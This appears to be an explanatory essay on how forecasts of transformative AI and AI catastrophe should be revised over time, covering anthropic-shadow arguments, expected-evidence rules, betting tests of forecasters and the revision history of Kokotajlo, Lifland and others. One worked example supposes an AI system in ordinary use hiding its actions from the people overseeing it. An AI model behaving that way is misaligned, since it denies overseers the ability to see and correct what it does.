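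But the world of 2035 would differ from today's in ways that nobody planned. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its largest source of chips. Some of these changes would slow AI down, while others would add competitors or put AI in the hands of people who have never thought about its dangers. A plan that relies on the goodwill of a particular company in 2026 therefore becomes less useful with every year of delay.

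### When delay adds to the danger

The design of AI could also change for the worse. Today's systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed grasp of what people value and makes it easier to train them to act on it. Forethought contrasts this with a system trained from nothing to win strategy games, and considers the possibility that developers will abandon today's approach the most convincing reason to think that later might be worse. Ord likewise sees an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety in AI that reasons in human language, because researchers can more or less read its thoughts. The longer transformative AI takes, the more chances developers have to give up this advantage for something more efficient.

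Another worry is that hardware will accumulate while something else holds AI back. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to the present race, but grants that it could backfire if computing power built up and many developers worked just below the permitted limit, ready to advance quickly when the ban ended. He suggests that a long ban might help prevent this if it came to seem normal and discouraged speculative investment, and that governments could also extend the ban to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

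Two of Ord's readers disagreed about how much the stock of hardware matters. One expected automated researchers to use up the easy improvements on existing chips and then stall until better chips came. The other thought that ten years' worth of ideas, followed by a month of retraining, would be enough to go from top human expert level to far beyond it. If the first reader is right, the amount of hardware in place when transformative AI arrives largely determines how far its capabilities jump. Over five more years, computing capacity would grow nearly 100-fold if it multiplied by 2.5 each year, and about fivefold if it multiplied by 1.4.

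How a quiet year changes the danger therefore depends on why it was quiet. If AI slowed because companies ran out of money for chips, no large surplus of hardware builds up, and the extra time is mostly a benefit. If AI stalled for lack of a new idea while companies kept building data centres, far more computing power would be available to exploit the idea when it came. In the running example, five years without arrival raise the weight of account B, in which AI needs new ideas, from 30% to 42%. A forecaster who fears stored-up hardware should expect the average danger of the remaining arrivals to rise a little, even if the risk under each account stays fixed.

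Overconfident forecasts made now could also make a late arrival more dangerous. Ord warns that if many years pass without the changes that people concerned about AI have described, the public may see their ideas as discredited, and these people may have little influence when AI does arrive. He expected some of this in 2027, because of how the press had reported *AI 2027*. He recommends avoiding statements that would look foolish if AI comes late. One reader saw a different harm, since AI companies justify pushing ahead by saying that AI is coming soon and that careful people should build it first.

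Catastrophes can also happen before transformative AI arrives. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually risky, because AI could make pandemics easier to engineer and great powers more likely to fight. A ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk at the 0.1% a year used earlier for catastrophes that don't depend on arrival. Delay would still lower total risk if it cut the risk given arrival by more than that.

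If "catastrophe" includes a lasting dictatorship, the risk may be lowest when transformative AI arrives at an intermediate date. Leaving AI takeover aside, the note estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it happened by 2045. It attributes the lower value in the 2027 case mainly to a few people seizing extreme power, and in the 2045 case mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

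A moderate decline in the risk of takeover and extinction seems the most defensible assumption. The arguments for it apply to most of the ways AI could be late, while stored-up hardware and a less safe design are dangers only in some of them. A threefold drop at the start of 2032 is much harder to justify, because nothing about that date would suddenly make AI safer.

### Whether survival so far is reassuring

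No AI has caused a catastrophe yet, and people have survived every other danger they have faced. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such records are misleading evidence of safety, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it. Observers will therefore never find one in their own past, however common such catastrophes are. The "shadow" is the set of histories that left no observers.

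Their example is a volcanic eruption so large that people have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in any million years is P, and the chance of surviving it is Q. For people who are alive afterwards, the chance that an eruption happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, the chance estimated from the survivors' record is 1/11, or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history provides no information about the frequency of events that would certainly kill everyone.

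Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by it. The calculation assumes survival, so it leaves out the strong evidence that survival provides that eruptions are rare.

Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They consider two values of P, 1/2 and 1/11. Among worlds that survive, this record is about four times as likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But a world with P at 1/2 had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods, against 39% for a world with P at 1/11, and this difference favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1. Combining the two ratios favours 1/11, the rate in the record, by about 70 to 1.

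Thomas compares ignoring the second effect to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. He also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and she estimates P from the record in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about the eruptions. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

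Toby Crisford had already defended the ordinary method in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Most replies to Thomas's paper appeared in the discussion of a forum post about it, Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Will Howard imagined a player who draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Anyone still playing after many rounds has seen only green balls, so every survivor will think the jar is safe, including those with dangerous jars. Howard thought this made their reasoning useless. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that most survivors do have safe jars, in exactly the proportion that Bayes' rule implies.

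Scott Alexander asked whether the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets, since someone will then survive somewhere however dangerous planets are. Lukas Finnveden worked out a case with two planets, in which a forecaster starts with even odds that the risk per period is 50% or 10% and survives one period. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk to 35.7%. If the forecaster instead reasons as a random member of all the observers who ever live, that probability falls only to 38.5%. Trammell, who had defended the paper, replied that this small difference comes from a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be, and that survival still counts as evidence in the usual way. Finnveden found this convincing, and they agreed that a full shadow would require an odd rule about which observers to count, one that nobody seems to have argued for.

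So survival is legitimate evidence, but for AI it is evidence about arrival. Ćirković and colleagues have a second model that makes the reason plain. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, and β the chance that a disaster is lethal. The chance of seeing k disasters and surviving them all is

C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

where C(N, k) counts the ways to place k disasters among N periods. If k is zero, β disappears from the formula. In their words, "we have no information about the danger of disasters".

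For transformative AI, α is the yearly chance of arrival and β is the risk given arrival. After seventy years without arrival, k, the number of survived disasters, is still zero. Those years are a reason to lower α but not to change β, unless the forecaster had already linked the two. If every value of β is equally likely at the start, the average estimate of β after k survived disasters is 1/(k + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The estimate stays at 1/2 until the first survived disaster and then drops to 1/3, but with transformative AI people may not get a second trial.

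### Years with capable systems in use

Weaker AI gives people more chances to observe whether AI behaves dangerously. Ord notes that with cars and guns, people met less powerful versions first and learned from harms they could manage. A year in which millions of people use capable AI can therefore be evidence about the risk of catastrophe once transformative AI arrives, provided that the dangerous behaviour would sometimes appear at that level of ability.

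Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives is equally likely to be 15% or 5%, which averages to 10%. Before 2027 begins, they name an incident to watch for, such as an AI system in ordinary use hiding its actions from the people overseeing it. They put the chance of at least one such incident in 2027 at 60% if the true risk is 15%, and at 20% if it is 5%. The table uses the running example's arrival forecast and ignores any other evidence of progress.

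| 2027, with no arrival | Risk given arrival | Chance of catastrophe by the end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| AI too weak for such an incident | 10% | 5.9% |
| Incident on record | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| No incident, and any would have become public | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| No incident on record, but half of such years go unreported | 9.4% | 5.5% |

The first row is the ordinary year without arrival. The last two rows differ because a clean record is evidence of lower risk only if someone was looking for incidents and would have published them. Poor reporting does not similarly weaken a recorded incident. If half of the years with an incident go unreported whatever the true risk, a published incident is still three times as likely under the 15% risk, so the estimate still rises to 12.5%. A forecaster who thinks dangerous AI would hide its aims should also bring the 60% and 20% closer together.

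Incidents can also prompt regulation or safer designs. Ord worries that if AI made five years' progress in one year, society would skip the failures that would otherwise lead to these responses. An incident in 2027 could therefore raise the estimated risk from an arrival in 2028, before anyone has had time to respond, and lower it for an arrival in 2040.

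## Checking a revised forecast against the earlier one

In the running example, the forecast of catastrophe by the end of 2056 starts at 6.3% and drops to 4.0% if five years pass without transformative AI. At the start of 2027, the forecaster already gives this drop a 62% chance. That can look like a mistake, since someone who expects to lower their forecast in five years seems to have a reason to lower it now.

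### Today's figure is an average

Let H be the event that someone is forecasting and E something they are about to find out. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Today's probability is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians knew it long before, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites Goldstein (1983) for it.

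In the running example, the forecast has a 62% chance of falling to 4.0%. It has a 38% chance of rising to 10% because transformative AI arrives, and it then stays there until people learn more about whether catastrophe will follow. The average is 0.617 × 4.0% + 0.383 × 10% = 6.3%. The small, likely fall is balanced by a larger but less likely rise, so a forecaster who went straight to 4.0% in 2027 would ignore the chance of an early arrival.

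Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) that drift of this kind is normal whenever a question asks if something will happen by a certain date. It also occurs without a deadline. Someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French election months beforehand should have thought the next piece of news was more likely to favour him than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the 60% is right only if good news is twice as likely as bad news. A forecast that moves steadily in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is slow to learn. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found slight momentum in that site's forecasts from one day to the next and none over two days.

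The rule forbids treating every outcome as support for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches, who saw that accusers took a woman's fleeing as proof of guilt and also took her staying as proof, because the devil had held her there. A forecaster can easily make a milder version of this error with the test of fast progress in 2027. There is an 11% chance that transformative AI arrives that year, which would move the catastrophe forecast to 10%; a 35% chance that it doesn't arrive but the test is passed, which would move the forecast to 7.1%; and a 54% chance that it doesn't arrive and the test is failed, which would move the forecast to 5.0%. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 6.3%, which matches the current forecast. A forecaster who would go up to 7.1% after a pass but stay at 6.3% after a failure should have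 started at 7.0%.

### The limit on expected alarm

Carlsmith's rule is that forecasters should never give more than a 1/x chance to their probability later being multiplied by x. The chance of a doubling can be at most one in two, and the chance of a tenfold rise at most one in ten. If a forecaster at 1% saw a 20% chance of later being at 10%, that possibility alone would add 2 percentage points to the average of their possible future forecasts, which should equal their current 1%.

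This limit holds no matter how often the forecast is checked. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with one coin and bets at fair odds has at most a 1/x chance of *ever* holding x coins. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this bound "quite tight" in practice. A rational forecast, divided by its starting value, behaves like that gambler's money.

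The chance of an expected rise is usually well below the limit. In the running example, the rise from 6.3% to 10% has a 38% chance, and the limit is 63%. The forecast for the boat approaching a possible waterfall had an 80% chance of rising from 8% to 10%, which reached the limit only because the other outcome was a drop to zero.

The limit is most restrictive for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the probability of AI doom below one in a thousand until the argument for it appears somewhere like *Nature*. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise their estimate above 1%, that estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The limit also applies to very high estimates. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

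### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's 2021 forecasts failed this kind of check. He gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of advanced AI by then, which together imply an 8% risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and he did not believe that figure.

The problem can be fixed by starting from the later estimate and working back. If he expected to put the risk at 20% once he saw such AI, his forecast for 2070 should have been at least 65% × 20%, or 13%. If the 65% is unchanged, even a forecast of 10% implies a risk of about 15% given such AI.

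He traces the error to asking for one overall number while the danger still feels remote. In his illustration, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart" and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall forecast should be 42%. But while GPT-6 is still far off, the 50% feels more like 20%, so they say 18%. They would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs for $30, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turned out scary. By then they would value the ticket at $50.

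The exercise assumes that the later judgement is the better one. Carlsmith grants that it may not be. For example, a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today because they know they will feel afraid on the plane. He also warns against applying the 1/x rule to numbers made up on the spot. A person pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. That ten-billion-fold increase breaks the rule, but it shows nothing about their judgement of the question.

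The rule also doesn't justify keeping a bad number. Under the rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that he was less than 50% likely to more than double his estimate, but he soon did so. He isn't sure that the evidence he saw after making the first estimate justified the change. He concludes that he may simply have been wrong, and that it is "best to just say oops".

### Forecasts that go back and forth

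Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and back to about 26%. A reader might suspect that a forecaster who reverses himself like this is overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offer a way to measure such overreaction in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

One way to measure how much a forecast has moved is to square each change and add up the squares. If a rational forecaster now gives an event probability p, the expected total by the time the answer is known is p(1 − p). For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the total is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average of the two totals is 3/16, which equals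 0.25 × 0.75.

Greenblatt also started at 25%, so the expected total of his squared revisions is 0.1875. The squares of his two revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.022, which is 12% of that total. It would take nineteen ten-point revisions to reach it, so two are not remarkable.

Many people revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. The measure works better on many forecasts than on one, and a single forecast that hardly moves always passes.

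To judge a forecaster's changing expected dates, readers need to know the spread around each one. A large change in a probability is recognisable because probabilities run from 0 to 1, but a ten-year shift in an expected date may be trivial for someone whose uncertainty covers centuries. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there is some set of beliefs that would usually lead a rational person to report it.

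### "Always twenty years away"

A forecaster who keeps saying a technology is "twenty years" away may be perfectly consistent, though people joke about technologies whose expected date keeps receding. If the hazard rate (the chance that the technology arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) is constant, the median arrival date stays the same distance ahead. At about 3.5% a year, that distance is twenty years.

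The record can still be evidence against the rate. The chance of going sixty years without the event was one in eight, because the survival probability halved three times in that period. At a rival rate of 0.5% a year, the chance was 74%, about six times as high. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would now give the faster one a 14% probability. Their median forecast for the event would have been 46 years away at the start and would be about 109 years away after the sixty years.

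A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should therefore expect the median date to move more than one year later for each year of waiting. Under Gott's formula it moves two years later per year, and in the running example it moves 26 years in five. If the median moves exactly one year per year, either the forecaster is certain of the rate or signs of progress have offset the confidence lost to waiting each year. Progress could do that for a while, but doing so for sixty years would be a strange coincidence. The median can move less than one year per year when the forecaster expects a particular period to be the most likely. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a shift of only about two years over the three years to January 2029.

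Someone who gave a median of twenty years every year for sixty years has made 41 forecasts whose twenty years are now up, and the event came later than the median in all of them. These forecasts overlap, and sixty years contain only three separate periods of twenty, so the chance of this is still one in eight. Treating the forecasts as 41 independent coin tosses would wrongly put the chance below one in two trillion.

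### Multiplying the chances of no arrival

The same calculation works for any forecaster who gives yearly figures. It multiplies together each year's chance of non-arrival, which is 1 minus the chance of arrival stated before that year. Someone who gave 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for four successive years gave a chance of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 58%, that all four would pass without arrival. That outcome is hardly a failure for this forecaster, even though the yearly figures kept rising.

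In *Logic of subjective probability* (2023), the mathematician Vladimir Vovk gives a scale for judging the product. He imagines a sceptic who starts with one coin and bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. If the sceptic stakes everything on "no arrival" each year, quiet years multiply the coin by 1 divided by the product, and the sceptic loses everything if there is an arrival. Vovk borrows the statistician Harold Jeffreys's labels for the result. The evidence against the forecaster is "not worth more than a bare mention" if the sceptic has less than about 3.2 coins, substantial up to 10, strong up to about 32, very strong up to 100 and decisive beyond that.

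| Forecast and quiet period | Stated chance of that period | Sceptic's coins | Evidence against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 2027–2031 | 62% | 1.6 | Bare mention |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% over four years | 58% | 1.7 | Bare mention |
| Account A alone, 2027–2031 | 33% | 3.1 | Bare mention |
| Median always 20 years away, 60 years | 12.5% | 8 | Substantial |
| 95% by a deadline that passes | 5% | 20 | Strong |
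| Laplace's rule, 1957–2026 | 1.4% | 71 | Very strong |

A low product is evidence against the series of figures as a whole, but the errors may be in the early figures. Laplace's rule had already lost its user 11 coins by the end of 1966, because it began with a 50% chance for the first year. The sceptic's money has grown by only 16% over the last ten years. The rule's poor overall record is therefore little evidence of whether its current figure of 1.4% a year is too high.

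The product also isn't the probability that the forecaster was right, which can't be worked out without a rival forecast for comparison. If another forecaster had given arrival a 2% chance in each of the four years, the quiet period would have had a 92% chance on those figures, so it should shift the odds between the two forecasters by a factor of about 1.6 in the rival's favour. A high product may also show only caution, since someone who gives arrival no chance at all will score 100% every year until it happens. To catch forecasts that are too low, the sceptic has to bet on arrival, which at account C's 0.5% a year would pay 200 coins for one.

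Vovk stresses that the sceptic must follow a protocol fixed in advance. Among a hundred sound forecasts that each give an event a 95% chance, about five will fail, so a critic who looks for failures will find them. The test must also use the probabilities published before each year began. If a forecast is conditional, such as one that assumes no government slowdown, bets for years that break the condition are cancelled.

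Vovk adds that coherence alone doesn't connect forecasts to reality. A forecaster can pass every averaging check and still be badly wrong about AI, so the record needs a separate test.

### Ten forecasters, one event

When several people forecast the same event, the sceptic should average the results of betting against them, not multiply them, because the bets win or lose together. Suppose ten people all gave 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for the same four years. The average is 1.7 coins, the same as for one person. Multiplying their ten products would give 0.4%, or 227 coins, and make the evidence wrongly appear decisive. Vovk (2024), in *Multiple testing in game-theoretic probability*, shows that a tester may always average the results for several forecasters, but may multiply them only if each step tests just one forecaster. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, reach the same rule for several analyses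 of one set of data. One forecaster's successive years can be multiplied because each bet begins only after the last one has ended.

Agreement among forecasters before the event is also weaker evidence than it seems. If their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of forecasts is equivalent to more than two. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) call such upper limits "remarkably low".

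In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) found that averaging many professional economists' forecasts cuts the typical squared error to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, with most of the gain coming from the first five to ten people. By the formula, averaging an unlimited number of economists reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.25 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. The gain is limited because economists work from much the same information.

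AI forecasters share much of their evidence, since they study the same benchmark results and read one another's posts. If they then defer to one another's judgement, their forecasts converge without anyone having learned anything. One commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* tries to prevent such "deference cascades" by publishing figures close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.

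### A short audit

Suppose that in January 2032 transformative AI still has not arrived, and the forecaster in the running example again publishes a 6.3% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2056. A reader can check this figure as follows.

1. Compare the definitions. The threshold, the conditions, the meaning of catastrophe and the deadline should all match the 2027 forecast. If the new figure covers "the next 30 years" instead, the number to compare it with is 4.5%.
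2. Delete the years that have passed from the old forecast. This gives 4.0%, so the repeated 6.3% is really an increase.
3. Ask what evidence accounts for the difference. Going from 4.0% to 6.3% multiplies the odds by 1.6, so the forecaster needs evidence about 1.6 times as likely if catastrophe is coming by 2056 as if it isn't.
4. Ask what the opposite evidence would have done. If nothing the forecaster might have seen would have taken the figure below 4.0%, it should have been higher from the start.
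5. Multiply the chances of no arrival that the forecaster published before each year. Here the product is 62%, which is no reason to distrust the forecast.
6. Divide the chance of catastrophe by the chance of arrival. If the chance of arrival by the end of 2056 is now 40%, then 6.3% implies a 16% risk given arrival, up from 10%. The forecaster should be able to say whether they believe the 16% and what they have learned about AI that would justify it.

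## How forecasts about AI have been revised

Checking a revision in this way requires a forecaster who has answered the same question at least twice. Few such records exist for AI. The longest come from a repeated survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and a few individuals. Over the past ten years, nearly all of these forecasters have moved their dates earlier, although the passing of years without transformative AI should by itself have moved them later.

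### Ten years of dates

Katja Grace led the same large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives the combined median as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so the median wait fell from 45 years to 37. The 2016 researchers had also given a 10% chance of arrival within nine years, and six of those years had passed without such machines by 2022. Ruling out those six years removes six or seven percentage points of probability and moves the 2016 median to about 2065. The 2022 researchers therefore expected such machines about six years earlier than the 2016 forecast implied.

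The median changed more in the next round, moving to 2047 in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this as a shift of thirteen years, since it puts the 2022 median at 2060. The passing of time can't explain any of that shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, but the respondents also changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as the year before, recruited through six publication venues instead of two.

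Forecasts have varied more with the wording of the question than from one year to the next. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines taking over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The thirteen-year shift is still some evidence of a change in opinion, because the wording stayed the same, but neither date is very reliable on its own.

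Metaculus asks when an AI system will be able to pass four tests, including a long conversation with judges who try to expose it and using a robot to assemble a model car. In 2020 the site's forecasters expected this to take about fifty years. By the end of 2024 they gave even odds that it would happen by 2031. In 2022 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, gave about a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2042. Early in 2023 the team gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Transformative AI and AGI are different thresholds, so some of the difference between Samotsvety's forecasts may not be a change of mind.

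Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and all of evolution. It then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median arrival date was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did this partly because she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind, so part of the ten-year shift reflects a change of definition. In a debate in late 2023, her median for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, compared with 4 years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil.

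Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have the most detailed personal records.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Median date (when given) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | about 2070 (2020), 2031 (2024) |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 (2020), about 2040 (2022) |
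| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (late 2020), 2027 (late 2022), 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), mid-2029 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo's | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2035 (early 2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (January 2026), mid-2033 (April 2026) |

Kokotajlo made his largest recent revision in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, when he moved his forecast date twenty years earlier within months. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The revisions that newspapers covered, in 2025 and 2026, changed the date by one to three years.

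### *AI 2027* and the move to later dates

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. While the team was working on it, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The essay suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, so only about one future in five would go faster.

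The team's method may also have favoured an early date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, from first to last. If writers ask at each stage what is most likely to happen next, the whole story tends to run fast, because a stage can overrun by years but can't finish years early. Suppose a project has four stages, each with a constant monthly chance of finishing and an average length of six months. The most likely length for each stage is then the shortest possible, so writers who always choose the most likely next step will have the project finish almost at once. But the most likely length for the whole project is 18 months, and the median is 22.

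In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. The new model put full automation of coding at least three years later than the old one, largely because the team assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was December 2030, and Lifland's was 2035.

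Elapsed time explains very little of this change. If Kokotajlo had given a 3% chance to the forecast milestone arriving in the nine months after *AI 2027*, ruling out those months would have moved his median by less than two months. The rest of the change came from the new model and from evidence about the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

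The 65% figure depends on grouping the predictions by category. Counted individually, they give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the figure was instead too high, because it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Someone replied that the leading company's revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. The criticism seems fair for early 2026, since the speed-up of research drove the whole scenario.

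Newspapers presented the January dates as a retreat. The Guardian's headline reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, although the new forecast gave no date for that. The team complained, justifiably, that reporters had compared an old most-likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years. The team also said it still believed, as it had all along, that superhuman AI might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year.

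### Three moves towards earlier dates

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, within three months of pushing them later. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The team gave several reasons. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR had also published a new version of its test, which showed a steeper trend. Partly because of this, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the required task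 length to one year.

That last change, cutting the requirement to a third, removes about 1.6 doublings. On a steady trend, this brings the forecast forward by six months at the new doubling time and nearly nine at the old one, or between a third and a half of the whole revision. It reflects a new opinion about how far there is to go, not a measurement of progress. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close. The three months that had passed without an automated coder could have pushed the median later by only a few weeks.

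By August the team had decided that task length was a poor guide, because nobody knows what length an automated coder needs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The team preferred uplift, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. Let U be today's uplift, U* the uplift at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and d the time in which U − 1 doubles. Then

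time until the automated coder = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, U* at 20 and d at five months. These values imply about 4.2 doublings over 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. That date is sensitive to how accurately today's uplift (U) is measured. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If U is 1.04, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

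After weighing everything, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Both were about half a year earlier than in April. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with them for the first time, gave a median of January 2029. Their ranges differ far more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, whereas Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. If no automated coder exists by January 2027, Kokotajlo would have to remove the ten percentage points of probability he gave to arrival before then, which would move his median a month or two later. The same news would change Lifland's forecast even less, because he gave only a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027.

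All three adjusted the model's forecasts. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland chose a later date than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when the old model forecast an AI as good as the best programmers by December 2028 and he forecast 2030. He now thought his date looked closer to the truth.

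One reader of the August update noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, although the date was now near and both had studied the same evidence for years. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The lack of convergence doesn't prove a mistake, since the same news can rightly move two people in opposite directions. A doubling time of four months is too slow for someone who expected AGI by 2027 and surprisingly fast for someone who had given that a 5% chance. But such news should bring the two forecasts together, and shared evidence has mostly moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's in the same direction by the same amount.

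The largest change came on 10 November. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their estimates varied by method. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI could do gave late 2027, and staff members' own estimates of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028.

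The team also kept its August model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median among the remaining futures was February 2027. This is a proper way to update if the model has the right form and only its inputs were uncertain. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had been that fast, so a sceptic betting against the model at its own odds would have turned one coin into more than 25. On Vovk's scale, that is strong evidence that something in the model was wrong, and a forecaster should then rely less on the few futures that happened to fit. The team listed possible errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion about them.

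| Period | Kokotajlo's revision | Effect of elapsed time | New data | New model or inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Top-expert AI: 2028 → December 2030 | Under two months later | Progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace | Less speed-up assumed before coding is automated |
| January to April 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 → mid-2028 | A few weeks later | Three new AI models on a fast trend | New version of METR's test, lower requirement |
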